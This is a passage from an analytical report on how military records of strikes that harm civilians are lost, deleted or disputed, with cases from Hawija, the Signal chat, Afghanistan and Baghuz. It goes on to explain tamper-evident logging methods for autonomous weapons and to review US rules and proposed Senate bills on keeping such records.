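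A second inquiry, led by a former head of the Dutch prosecution service, then traced the file through ten years of archives. Its report, Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), explains that an F-16 records on a removable hard disk, which the next flight overwrites. The unit's rules required crews to save clips only when they had used weapons, so this video had no set place. Someone saved 4 minutes and 25 seconds of it anyway, less than an hour after landing, and sensibly put it in the folder for the attack. But that folder was dated 2 June, so a search for 3 June found nothing.

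In the summer of 2022 the ministry's operations directorate asked the base at Leeuwarden for the video, because survivors and relatives had sued the state. The directorate already had footage of the attack, so it told the base to leave out "weapon video". The base left out the entire video folder, including the clip the directorate wanted.

The official in charge of the file was an experienced F-16 pilot. He knew that the recorders overwrite old data and had never knowingly seen the video, so he concluded that it was gone. He told a colleague it had not been relevant enough to keep. In the reply that reached the Sorgdrager commission, his guess that the video was gone had become a judgement on its contents, with the added claim that the images had given "no new insights" compared with an earlier damage assessment.

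The unit had included 26 seconds of the video in a compilation for the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar. Officials showed this compilation to four defence ministers between 2015 and 2025, and the Sorgdrager commission had a copy, but nobody recognised the morning footage in it.

The Sorgdrager commission wrote in April 2025 that the ministry had withheld a crucial source, but left open whether it had done so knowingly. Brouwer's commission found no evidence of intent, which is credible because someone who wanted to hide the video would be unlikely to have left copies at two air bases. The editing program's log files also survived. They show when the unit saved its clips and which accounts it used, so this part of the chronology does not depend on memory.

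The finding has limits. In a memo, the Ministerie van Defensie (2025) advised the minister to say that he could not follow a suggestion to question personnel under oath. Brouwer's commission spoke to about 30 people, mostly in exploratory conversations that it did not record in writing. Several members of the military told the Sorgdrager commission that they had seen the video in The Hague just after the June 2015 attack, but Brouwer's commission concluded that the full clip could not have been there then.

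The after-action report probably did more to keep the deaths out of the official account. The Dutch commander in Jordan suspected civilian deaths and told The Hague, but he left them out of the report because he thought it should contain only hard evidence, by which he meant visible bodies. Prosecutors, who use such reports to decide whether to investigate, received it that June without the video and took no action. After watching the video, which shows part of a residential district in ruins, the Sorgdrager commission concluded that a truthful report would have led to an investigation at once.

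### Messages set to disappear

In Hawija, officials blamed routine overwriting for the loss of a video that still existed. In a 2025 case, a timer did erase a record. On 15 March, about two hours before the first US strikes of the Yemen campaign, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent launch and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat's 19 members included a journalist from The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had invited by mistake.

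US law and Pentagon policy require officials who create a record on an unofficial account to forward a complete copy to an official account within 20 days. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging...* (2025) found that Hegseth and his office had not done this. Staff took screenshots of his phone on 27 March, three days after The Atlantic published its first article about the chat. The messages about the strikes were already gone because a member of the chat had set messages to delete automatically. This happened at least eight days before the legal deadline, so an official who waited until the last permitted day could not have saved them.

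The report contains no allegation that anyone chose the auto-delete setting to destroy evidence. A Pentagon lawyer attributed the failure to keep copies to Hegseth's busy work and travel schedule, but supplied no documents to support this. That explanation may be true, but once the timer was running, the messages would disappear unless someone acted.

The Inspector General had to rely partly on The Atlantic's transcript of the chat. The White House had compiled a fuller version from participants' phones and published material, but the Pentagon refused to hand it over, saying the department had not created it. Hegseth also declined to be interviewed or to provide his phone.

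The evaluation covered security and record-keeping, not civilian casualties. But someone investigating a death in those strikes might want to know what senior officials believed about the target, and when. Messages like these, which no weapon's log contains, could help answer that.

### The special forces server

British special forces are under investigation for allegedly killing detainees and unarmed civilians during raids in Afghanistan. In 2016, during the military police's murder investigation, a contractor ran a program called SDelete on a special forces server. The BBC reported in 2024 that the police had required that nobody modify or delete any data before they took the server, and that a staff officer had agreed in writing.

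When a user deletes a file, the computer normally just marks the space as free, and an expert can often recover the contents. The program SDelete overwrites that space. Investigators could tell that someone had used it to wipe the disk, but a police technician wrote afterwards that "there is no way of understanding what the data was".

The contractor said that the data was about to move to a new system and that erasing deleted files first would speed up the move. That is plausible if technicians were copying the whole disk, including free space. If they were copying only the current files, erasing the deleted ones would not have helped, because those would not have been copied. Records of the migration could show which method they used.

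The lead investigator, Major Jason Wright, wrote in his logbook that the deletion could have been either an error within special forces headquarters or an intentional act to keep the data from the police. He also recorded that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, the day before the police could collect it. A second deletion just before a police collection makes coincidence less likely, but does not prove that the deletions were planned.

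According to Declassified UK, counsel to the public inquiry went further, alleging that the data was "forensically wiped as part of a cover-up". A special forces witness said he had not known that the data was relevant. The inquiry has not yet made a finding. It also heard that the military police were told to "take no action" over the deletion, according to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told take no action over special forces data deletion*. A senior police officer had already told Wright not to use his legal power to seize the server, which left the evidence with the organisation the police were investigating.

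The data may not be lost. The inquiry learned of back-up drives that the Ministry of Defence had previously said did not exist, according to *Chair's update* (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2025). A military crime unit helped it seize drives from special forces sites. Specialists made a master copy of the terabytes of data they held to preserve the evidence, and a second copy to work on. They were still examining the data in March 2026, according to *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2026). If the back-ups predate the wipe, as the BBC's report suggests, a comparison could show which files were deleted, though investigators would need other evidence to establish why.

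### The disputed strike log in Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Syria, during the last battle for Islamic State's territory there. Hathaway and Khan's article on mistakes in war opens with this strike and others. According to a New York Times investigation quoted by Airwars, a secret US task force had called in the strike without the air command in Qatar knowing. Two people who had read the chat log of those watching the drone video recalled the message "We just dropped on 50 women and children". A first assessment put the death toll at about 70.

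Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* notes that Central Command did not publicly acknowledge the strike until November 2021, after the newspaper had sent it the findings. The most serious allegation about the records is that a unit deliberately made false entries in the strike log, "clearly seeking to cover up the incidents", as quoted in The Promethean, a student newspaper. No official inquiry has publicly confirmed the allegation.

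If an officer types a false reason for an attack at the time, the log is wrong even if nobody ever edits it. An investigator would have to compare the entry with something the officer did not write, such as the drone video, the aircraft's weapon data or the chat.

The Pentagon ordered General Michael Garrett to review a 2019 strike in Syria that killed dozens of civilians. Military Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that the review covered the strike, the earlier investigations and the reporting up the chain of command. The article also notes that Garrett had led the Army's command for the region until ten days before the strike, which makes him a questionable choice for an independent review.

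Garrett concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians, according to Middle East Eye's *US: Pentagon rejects claims it hid civilian casualties in 2019 Syria strike*. The number of women and children in the chat message is more than twelve times his civilian count, but it was only a hurried estimate.

The review found no violation of the law of war and rejected the claim of a cover-up, according to The Washington Times (2022). It concluded, however, that failures to follow policy "at multiple levels of command" had delayed reports of the casualties. An insider quoted by Common Dreams (2022) disputed this: "We believe there was no reporting". The Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent.

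Human Rights Watch's *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) notes that the Pentagon published a summary but not the full report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the disputed log entries against the video. The allegation of false entries remains unproven, and its official rejection is also hard to verify.

### What changes when the weapon writes the log

False entries like those alleged in Baghuz would be harder to make in an autonomous weapon's log, because the weapon's software writes the log. Someone would have to change the software or the stored data, which takes more skill and access than typing a sentence. People would still write the after-action report, though, and could leave out a suspicion, as the Dutch commander did.

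Connected weapons may also leave more copies of their logs. Suppose a drone sends its entries to a control station, a relay aircraft and a headquarters. If each copy has a one in ten chance of being lost by accident, independently of the others, all three copies will be lost for only one log in a thousand. But the copies may share a retention schedule and so expire on the same day. The drone also can't send copies if the link fails, and a copy is no help if nobody remembers that it exists, as happened with the copies of the Hawija video.

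Autonomy could make other failures easier, such as remote deletion, although there are no documented cases involving autonomous weapons. If a weapon can erase its memory on command, a single message might clear a whole fleet's records, by mistake or on purpose, whereas the British contractor needed access to a particular server. The best remaining trace would be the control station's record of the command, which the people who sent it might also control.

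Software can also prevent a weapon from recording some of what it detects. Suppose engineers send out an update that saves radio capacity by storing only detections with a score above 0.50. The log will then have no entry for a child detected with a score of 0.30. Nobody has to delete anything after the strike, and the log will look complete. An investigator would have to find the update, which might be months old, and ask who approved it and whether anyone had warned about its effect on casualty reports. Software that condenses the log for human readers can leave out still more information.

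Contractors may also hold some of the data. A manufacturer might collect images and error reports to improve its product, and keep them for as long as its contract requires. The armed force could then truthfully say that it has no such record. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for withholding the full Signal chat, saying that another body had created it. A company also has a commercial interest in hiding its software's mistakes. But a unit that wanted to erase its own log could not easily delete a copy on the manufacturer's servers.

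### Legitimate reasons to filter

Armed forces have good reasons not to keep or publish everything. The Inspector General noted that if Hegseth's message had reached the Houthis, they might have countered the US forces or moved people and equipment out of the way. Most of that danger ended with the attack, but information about how a weapon works can stay sensitive for decades. After the Hawija video turned up, the Ministerie van Defensie (2025) agreed to show a close-up recording of the attack with the operational data removed. It kept a wider view secret because the footage revealed too much about how F-16s operate, and partner countries still fly them.

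Obscuring details in shared footage does little harm as long as the original survives. The Dutch unit in Jordan obscured tactical details in the clips it sent to Qatar but kept the unaltered footage, so investigators could later compare the two. Refusing all requests for footage is riskier. In 2019, when members of the public requested footage of the attack and the damage, the ministry applied a general policy, based on a 2018 court ruling, of keeping such footage secret. Officials did not open the folder to assess the images, so they missed an early chance to find the video.

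Limited storage is a weaker excuse for losing event entries than for losing video. At the data rates of the hypothetical munition described earlier, 1,000 drones flying ten hours a day would produce about 8,000 terabytes of video a year, but only about 130 terabytes of event entries. A force might reasonably overwrite most of the video after a few months and keep the entries for decades. F-16 pilots already make such choices in flight, switching off the recorder during long, uneventful stretches to leave room for take-off, attacks and landing. Such choices can lose footage of a moment that nobody recognises as important until later.

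Footage and logs can also expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as a family filmed in its yard or an informant whom an armed group would kill. In the British inquiry, the chair protects vulnerable witnesses by restricting who can attend some hearings. But the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan reports that he rejected the ministry's request for blanket redactions of witness testimony. He decides case by case, which takes longer but requires someone to give a reason for each deletion. He also called a proposal to pause all publication until a later stage of the hearings "untenable".

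The enemy may also capture the weapon. Its engineers could learn from an intact memory which shapes trigger an attack, how high the software's thresholds are and which places it avoids. Fighters could then disguise their vehicles or park them next to protected sites. Erasing the memory of a captured weapon is therefore reasonable if the control station already has a copy of the log. If the link failed before the attack, as it did in the hypothetical, the erasure destroys the only record.

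## Making changes and gaps in a log detectable

A force that holds the only copy of a log can edit or erase it, and software cannot stop this. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that preventing deletion takes a physical medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a paper printout. But engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that an outsider who receives it later can tell if someone changed or removed entries. The basic methods are decades old and need little computing power. Missing entries are harder to detect when the weapon never wrote them.

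### Hashes and signatures

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a word or an hour of video. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole result. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to find two.

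The draft standard for robot recorders described earlier requires only a checksum, which catches accidental corruption but not forgery, because a forger can easily write a false entry with the same checksum as the true one. He cannot do this with a hash, but he can replace the stored hash with the hash of his false entry. A hash therefore protects a record only if the forger cannot replace the hash.

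A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key. In *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, Lamport (2010) recalls proposing the first method around 1975, which needs only a hash function. Suppose a commander wants to sign either "yes" or "no" to an attack. He picks a secret random number for each answer and publishes the hashes of both numbers. To sign "yes", he reveals the number for "yes". Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published value, and nobody else could have worked out the number from its hash.

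Lamport's method was impractical because each signed bit used up a lot of published key. Modern methods use a reusable pair of keys, a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. The signer usually signs a record's hash instead of the record itself, so one short signature can cover an hour of video.

If a drone signs each entry separately, nobody without the drone's private key can alter an entry without being detected. But someone could delete an entry along with its signature, and all the remaining signatures would still be valid.

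### A chain of four entries

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital equivalent of the scientist's lab notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert or remove one unnoticed. Their solution was to include information from earlier records, in hashed form, in each new one. Applied to a log, this gives a hash chain, which follows the rule

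hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ)

where mᵢ is an entry, hᵢ is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and || means that the software joins the two items end to end. The following log of a drone strike is invented, as are its hashes, which have four characters instead of the 64 that SHA-256 would give:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 Vehicle 8 detected: rocket launcher 0.94 | 7c1e |
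| 2 | 09:14:05 Child in view, 12 m from vehicle 8: 0.71 | b05a |
| 3 | 09:14:09 Missile released at vehicle 8 | 19f3 |
| 4 | 09:14:21 Vehicle 8 hit | e6d8 |

The chain starts from an agreed value, here 0000. The software joins 0000 to entry 1 and hashes the result, which gives 7c1e. It then joins 7c1e to entry 2 and hashes that to get b05a, and does the same for entries 3 and 4. An investigator checks the log by repeating the four calculations and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

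Now someone changes entry 2 to "No person in view". When the investigator hashes 7c1e with the new text, the result is 42c7 instead of b05a, so entry 2 fails the check. If the forger also replaces the stored b05a with 42c7, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because hashing 42c7 with "Missile released at vehicle 8" gives d90b instead of 19f3. If the forger also recalculates the hashes of entries 3 and 4, all four entries pass, but the last hash is now 5a6e.

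| Check | Forger changes entry 2 only | Forger also replaces its hash | Forger recalculates all later hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Entry 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Entry 3 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Entry 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Last hash is e6d8 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Only someone who noted e6d8 beforehand can detect the complete rewrite. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a biosecurity screening tool for AI systems, reports this weakness in the tool's audit log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, so the chain reveals accidental changes and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

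### Keys that the drone erases

The forger in the example can recalculate the chain because anyone can run a hash function. Schneier and Kelsey made the calculation depend on secrets that the device no longer has. They were thinking of devices such as electronic wallets, which a thief might break open between visits to the bank. The device shares a first key, k₁, with a trusted computer elsewhere. It then does the following:

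1. It uses k₁ to calculate a tag for the hash of entry 1. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key.
2. It calculates the next key, k₂ = H(k₁), and erases k₁.
3. It uses k₂ for entry 2, replaces it with k₃, and continues by the rule kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

If enemy soldiers open the drone after entry 4, they find only k₅. To remove the mention of the child from entry 2, they would need new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4, which require the keys k₂, k₃ and k₄. To get k₄ from k₅, they would have to run the hash function backwards. The trusted computer still has k₁, so it can calculate all the keys and check every tag.

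The soldiers can still write whatever they like from entry 5 onwards. Cryptographers call the protection of earlier entries forward integrity, and *EmLog* (2017), which proposes using protected hardware to log events on small devices, credits Bellare and Yee with formalising it. In Bellare and Yee's scheme, the device replaces its key at regular intervals instead of after every entry. All four entries in the example fall within 20 seconds, so if the drone changed its key once a minute, someone who extracted the key straight after the strike could rewrite the child's entry.

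Erasing keys protects the log from people who get hold of the drone after the strike, such as enemy soldiers or a crew that wants to hide a mistake. It does not protect the log from a ministry that issued the drone and kept a copy of k₁, because anyone with k₁ can produce a false log that passes every check. The trusted computer's operator could do the same. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key signatures so that an auditor can check the entries without holding a key that could forge them. But whoever generated the private keys may still have copies, so a court would want to know who generated them.

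### Proving one entry among a million

An inquiry might be allowed to see the entry about the child but not the rest of the log. With a hash chain, it would have to process every later link to confirm that the entry is part of the log. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in *A Certified Digital Signature* (1990), makes this check much shorter.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, which can stand for the four entries of the strike log. The software hashes each entry separately, giving a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Finally it hashes ab and cd together to get a single value at the top, the root. If any entry changes, so does the root.

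To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the military gives an investigator the entry and two hashes, a and cd. She can then confirm the entry without reading the other three. She hashes it to get b, combines b with a to get ab, combines ab with cd, and checks that the result is the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million entries is about 20 doublings of a single entry (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so a proof for one of them takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The full log would take up about a gigabyte if each entry were one kilobyte. At the earlier hypothetical's rate of ten entries a second, it would take about 56 half-hour flights to produce a million entries.

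In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach tested a more elaborate tree on 80 million real log events. Proving that one event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took three kilobytes with their prototype. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, enough for 175 munitions each logging ten entries a second.

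Such a proof shows that an entry is in the log, but the military could still choose which entries to reveal. Crosby and Wallach address this by attaching a summary to every hash in the tree. For example, the root could include the number of entries about people. If the root records six and the military produces four, the inquiry knows that two are missing. A force could use the same method to show that it had deleted only entries past an agreed age, which would help distinguish routine overwriting from the destruction of evidence. *Secure Audit Logs with Verifiable Excerpts* (Hartung, 2016) describes another scheme for checking part of a log without the rest.

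### Witnesses and conflicting versions

The most useful safeguard against an owner who can rewrite the whole log is a witness, an outside party that keeps a copy of the latest hash. If a court office had received e6d8 at 09:15, the ministry could not later produce the version that ends in 5a6e without the office noticing. The office could keep the hash without seeing what is in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, criticises Amazon's cloud logs because users can check their integrity only by trusting Amazon, which fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

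Witnesses can also conspire with the owner. Haber and Stornetta considered the possibility that a forger and a time-stamping service might together invent a long false chain. In one of their schemes, the record's own hash determines which members of a large network must sign it, so the forger cannot choose the signers. If half the members were corrupt and each record needed 40 signatures, he would have to try about a trillion (2⁴⁰) versions of the record to find one whose signers were all accomplices. Asking 40 outsiders to sign each log would be impractical for a military, but it could use three, and a forger would then have to corrupt all of them.

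An owner might also keep two logs. A ministry could give a parliamentary committee the version that ends in e6d8, which includes the child, and a court the version that ends in 5a6e, which omits her. Each log is consistent and matches the last hash its recipient has held from the start, so neither body finds a fault. They would discover the deception if they compared hashes. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to share the signed hashes they receive, or the log's owner to publish them where everyone sees the same one. If the owner has signed two different hashes for the same log at the same length, those hashes prove that the owner cheated, even to people without clearance to read either version.

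Auditors also need to regularly compare a log's newer hashes with its older ones. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, an auditor who holds the root hashes from Monday and Friday can ask for a short proof that Friday's log still contains everything in Monday's, unchanged. If the log's owner knows that nobody will check a particular hash, the owner can tamper with the entries it covers without being noticed.

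A weapon that is out of contact cannot send anything to a witness. *Accountability of Things* (2023), on logging by smart devices, calls the time between writing an entry and submitting it a "vulnerability window". Its remedy is similar to Schneier and Kelsey's: the device keeps overwriting a secret value, so someone who breaks in before the next submission cannot reconstruct the old values. This protects against an intruder, but not against an owner who knows the starting value and can rewrite the log at any time during the window. If a ground robot submits one hash a week, its owner has up to a week to do so.

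Keeping the window short takes very little bandwidth. A 32-byte hash takes less than three milliseconds to send over the weak link of 100 kilobits per second described earlier. Schneier and Kelsey suggested reading a shortened hash of 20 digits over the telephone. They also proposed that devices exchange their latest hashes. A drone returning to base could then carry the hash of another drone's log, and anyone who later altered that log would have to alter the returning drone's log as well to avoid detection. But if the other drone's memory is destroyed, the hash is of little use, because nobody can reconstruct the entries from it.

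### Finding what is missing

All the methods so far protect a log's integrity but not its completeness. Ojewale and colleagues likewise list coverage and immutability as separate qualities of a good audit trail. If the drone's software had not recorded the child because 0.71 was below its recording threshold, the log would have contained only the other three entries. They would still have formed an unbroken chain with valid tags, and the witness's hash would have matched.

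Cutting off the end of a log is also easy to hide because, as *BioFirewall* notes, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without entries 3 and 4, the strike log would show that the drone detected a child near its target and apparently never fired.

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect gaps. If the software numbers its entries and the log goes from 211 to 214, two entries are missing. The weapon should also number its flights, since otherwise a unit could withhold the log of an entire flight without leaving a gap. Sequence numbers do not reveal entries missing from the end of the log unless a witness holds the latest number along with the latest hash.

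Regular "still running" entries show when the recorder was working. If a drone writes one every ten seconds and the log has none between 14:20 and 14:32, the recorder was off, it failed, or someone removed the entries. At 100 bytes each, these entries take up 36 kilobytes an hour. They make it harder to switch off logging unnoticed, but someone could still blame the gap on a fault. Engineers could also design the weapon so that it cannot fire unless the recorder is working. Commanders might not accept this, because a broken memory card could then disable a weapon during a battle. A compromise is to allow an override and have the control station log the name of whoever uses it.

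In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the device registers each new log with the trusted computer, so nobody can later claim that the log never existed, and writes a closing entry when it finishes the log. A missing closing entry is suspicious in an electronic wallet, but a munition that explodes on impact is normally destroyed before it can write one.

An attacker can make a deletion look like a crash. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes a system that makes such a fake easier to recognise. It encrypts every entry and stores it in a position that looks random to anyone without the key. A real crash loses the most recent entries, but a forger can't tell which those are and so removes entries from all over the log. The system could help investigators who recover a damaged drone, as long as part of its memory survives.

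More complicated schemes bring risks of their own. One approach combines the signatures of all entries into one running signature, so that deleting entries from the end of the log invalidates the signature. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke two schemes of this type and a third called LogFAS. He found errors in the mathematical proofs of security that accompanied all three.

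Counting munitions can reveal gaps without relying on the log. Suppose a unit's stock records and logs for a month look like this:

| | Loitering munitions |
|---|---|
| Issued to the unit | 40 |
| Returned unused | 3 |
| Used or lost (40 − 3) | 37 |
| Engagement logs received | 35 |
| Unexplained (37 − 35) | 2 |

The two munitions may have crashed after the enemy jammed them, or a soldier may have sold them. They may also have attacked something, and their logs either failed to arrive or were suppressed. The normal loss rate helps in judging which explanations are likely. If 5 per cent of these munitions crash without a log in exercises, one would expect about two out of 37 to do so, whereas ten would need explaining.

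Auditors should match serial numbers as well as totals. If one munition's log is in the archive twice, the 35 logs cover only 34 munitions, and three munitions are unexplained instead of two. Auditors can also use the serial numbers to find each missing munition's last "still running" entry, which shows when and roughly where it was last in contact. If villagers report deaths nearby within the hour, assessors can no longer dismiss the claim for lack of a matching recorded strike.

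Reconciliation works best if different people keep the stock records and the logs, because anyone hiding a strike would then have to falsify both or find an accomplice. It is less useful for guns, which fire too many rounds to account for individually, and useless for lasers. It also cannot show whom a munition killed.

### False entries in a genuine log

Neither cryptography nor stock-keeping can correct a log that was wrong from the start. If the drone's software had labelled the child a dog, the chain would preserve "dog". It would also preserve the errors if an enemy fed the drone a false satellite position, or if someone installed software that never reports people. Kelsey warned in 2006 that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

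Schneier and Kelsey's scheme assumes that the device works properly until someone captures it. That assumption is reasonable when the suspect is an enemy who shot down the drone, but less safe when the suspect is the force that built, programmed and maintained it. A witness can hold that force to its first version of events, but that version may already be false. Investigators can test it by keeping the sensor frames as well as the labels, and by comparing the log with records that the force did not make. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests recovering flight logs, images and video from drones that crash or are shot down, but cautions that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

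Hashes would make such finds stronger evidence. In the earlier example of a resident who pulls a memory card from the wreckage, the defence could question everyone who had handled it. But if the card's contents produce the same hash that a witness received during the flight, nobody can have changed them since. The match covers only entries written before the weapon sent that hash. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the device calculates the chain from the encrypted entries, so investigators could confirm that the card is genuine even if they cannot read it.

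### Committing to a secret record

A military could also give out a hash of a record it wants to keep secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hash does not disclose the record, but it prevents the military from later presenting a different record as the original.

Gubrud and Altmann's "glass box" scheme uses hashes to make changes to a record detectable. For each attack, the box stores the time and a hash of the state's record, which together form a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the identifiers during regular visits. If they later suspect an illegal autonomous attack, they ask for the record and hash it themselves, and the two hashes will not match if even one bit of the record has changed.

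Altmann says that the organisation could also pick attacks at random, and that the delay might be months but probably not much more than a year. By then the record should be of little use to the enemy. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. Governments could adopt the scheme before any treaty exists if they agreed on a trusted intermediary to hold the hashes.

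Commitments would also suit autonomous weapons. Before launch, a force could commit to the software version, the rules, the no-strike list and the search area. If a munition then hit a hospital, the force could not replace an outdated no-strike list with a corrected one without detection, even if the explosion had destroyed the munition's own log.

Someone who steals the hash of a short log entry could recover the entry by hashing every possible value until one matches. An entry that contains only a time of day, to the second, and a score between 0.00 and 1.00 has 86,400 × 101, or about 8.7 million, possible values, which a laptop could hash in seconds. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the stored hashes would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true of records that include video. To protect short entries, the software can add a long random number to each entry before hashing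 it and reveal the number only along with the entry.

The number and timing of hashes may also reveal information. If a force publishes one for every attack, its enemies can count the attacks. The force could avoid this by combining each day's records in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root, because the root is 32 bytes long whether there were no attacks that day or 300.

A dishonest force could commit to two different records of the same attack and later reveal the more convenient one. The rules would therefore have to allow only one commitment for each weapon and flight. A force could also falsify the record before hashing it, which is harder if the hash is due within minutes, before anyone knows who died. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study how a force could cheat.

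Commitments may need to stay reliable for years. Africa Command added the boy from El Burr to its count after seven years, and the Hawija video turned up after almost ten. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) considers records that must stay trustworthy even if someone builds a powerful quantum computer. A forger with such a machine could fake many of the signatures in use today, and so sign a false log and backdate it. Hash functions are less vulnerable. Archivists can protect an old record by having a witness time-stamp it again, together with its original signature, using a newer method before the old method becomes insecure.

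A commitment might have helped the Dutch ministry as well as its critics. If the ministry had given an outside body the hash of the morning footage from Hawija in June 2015, its staff could later have searched the archives for a file with the same hash. The misleading date on the folder would not have mattered, because a file's name and location do not affect its hash. The search would have found only exact copies, so it would have missed the 26 seconds of the footage in the compilation for Qatar. If it had found nothing, the ministry could not have claimed that the video had never existed, though it could still have said that the video was lost, and the hash would not in any case have given anyone the right to see it.

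## What laws and military rules require to be recorded

Hashes and witnesses can protect a log only if the weapon keeps one, and an armed force may decide not to require one. Whether a law or rule prevents this depends on whether it requires a log, what the log must contain, how long the force must keep it, whether it must be tamper-evident, and who outside the command may read it. None of the rules and proposals below firmly settles all five points for autonomous weapons.

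### American rules already in force

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023. It requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Relevant personnel must also be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources, but the directive does not require a weapon to log each attack. An auditor could examine every image used to train a classifier without learning what it detected during a particular attack.

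The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, have the same limit. One of the five principles is that AI must be "traceable", but this mainly concerns how people build a system rather than what it does in use. Relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents must be open to audit. A munition with good design documents could meet that standard even if its memory was lost in every attack.

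Federal records law requires the head of each agency to make and preserve adequate documentation of the agency's decisions and essential transactions, partly to protect the rights of people directly affected by the agency's activities. Those people would seem to include a family whose house was hit by a munition. But the law does not list which events a machine must log, and it covers only information that an agency has preserved or that is worth preserving as evidence of its work. A unit might argue that raw sensor data is not worth preserving. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can overrule an agency on what counts as a record.

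An agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the Archivist has approved, so the retention period depends on the schedule rather than a fixed legal minimum. Regulations under the same law call for controls, such as audit trails, to ensure that electronic records remain complete and unaltered, which comes close to requiring tamper evidence. However, the regulations concern the systems agencies use to manage records, and a munition may never send its log to such a system.

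A wartime exception also lets the head of an agency authorise the destruction of records at military sites outside the continental United States. It applies during a war with another country or when a foreign attack seems imminent. Either keeping the records must be harmful to US interests, or they must take up urgently needed space and have too little value to justify it. The official who directs the destruction must send the Archivist a written report describing the records within six months, which could at least show an investigator that they had existed.

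### Three Senate bills

In June 2026 three senators introduced separate bills that would require records from military AI. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682; U.S. Senate, 2026), would apply to autonomous weapons and other military AI, including decision-support systems such as Maven. These systems would have to keep records "sufficient to enable post-engagement review" of relevant target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions.

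The review covers compliance with the bill's own requirements, chiefly that commanders and operators can understand, supervise and stop the weapon, and that its use is lawful. The clause does not require a record of who was hurt. In the hypothetical attack described earlier, a munition mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher and killed three people in the house beside it. The munition's log could omit those three people and still contain everything the clause lists.

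"Decision logic" is also hard to record, because a neural network's scores do not come with reasons that can be logged. The Pentagon would have to decide whether logging the result of the rule check is enough.

The bill's duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could argue that saving the log of a munition that explodes is impracticable, and the Pentagon could accept only the control station's copy. In the hypothetical, that copy ended almost eleven minutes before impact. The bill does not require anyone to explain in writing why a fuller record was impracticable. It also sets no retention period and has no rule on tamper evidence or on custody outside the military. A unit that overwrote its logs after a month might break federal records law but would not clearly violate this bill.

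Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents. Units would report malfunctions, unintended behaviour, and cases in which a system selected or engaged a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Near misses could be valuable evidence. If several munitions had labelled lorries as rocket launchers but run out of battery before attacking, the next commander could learn of the error from the units' reports.

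But someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. Anyone who had only the control station's copy would probably take the attack on the lorry for a success. The bill also does not list civilian deaths as reportable incidents. If the munition had hit a real rocket launcher and killed the same three people behind the wall, the weapon would have worked as intended and the unit might not have had to report anything.

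The bill tells the Secretary of Defense to model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. In the best-known American system, run by NASA, pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them, which encourages honesty about small errors. A military repository with similar protection would help engineers, but investigators who needed names would still depend on the logs. Congress would receive a classified briefing on trends at least twice a year.

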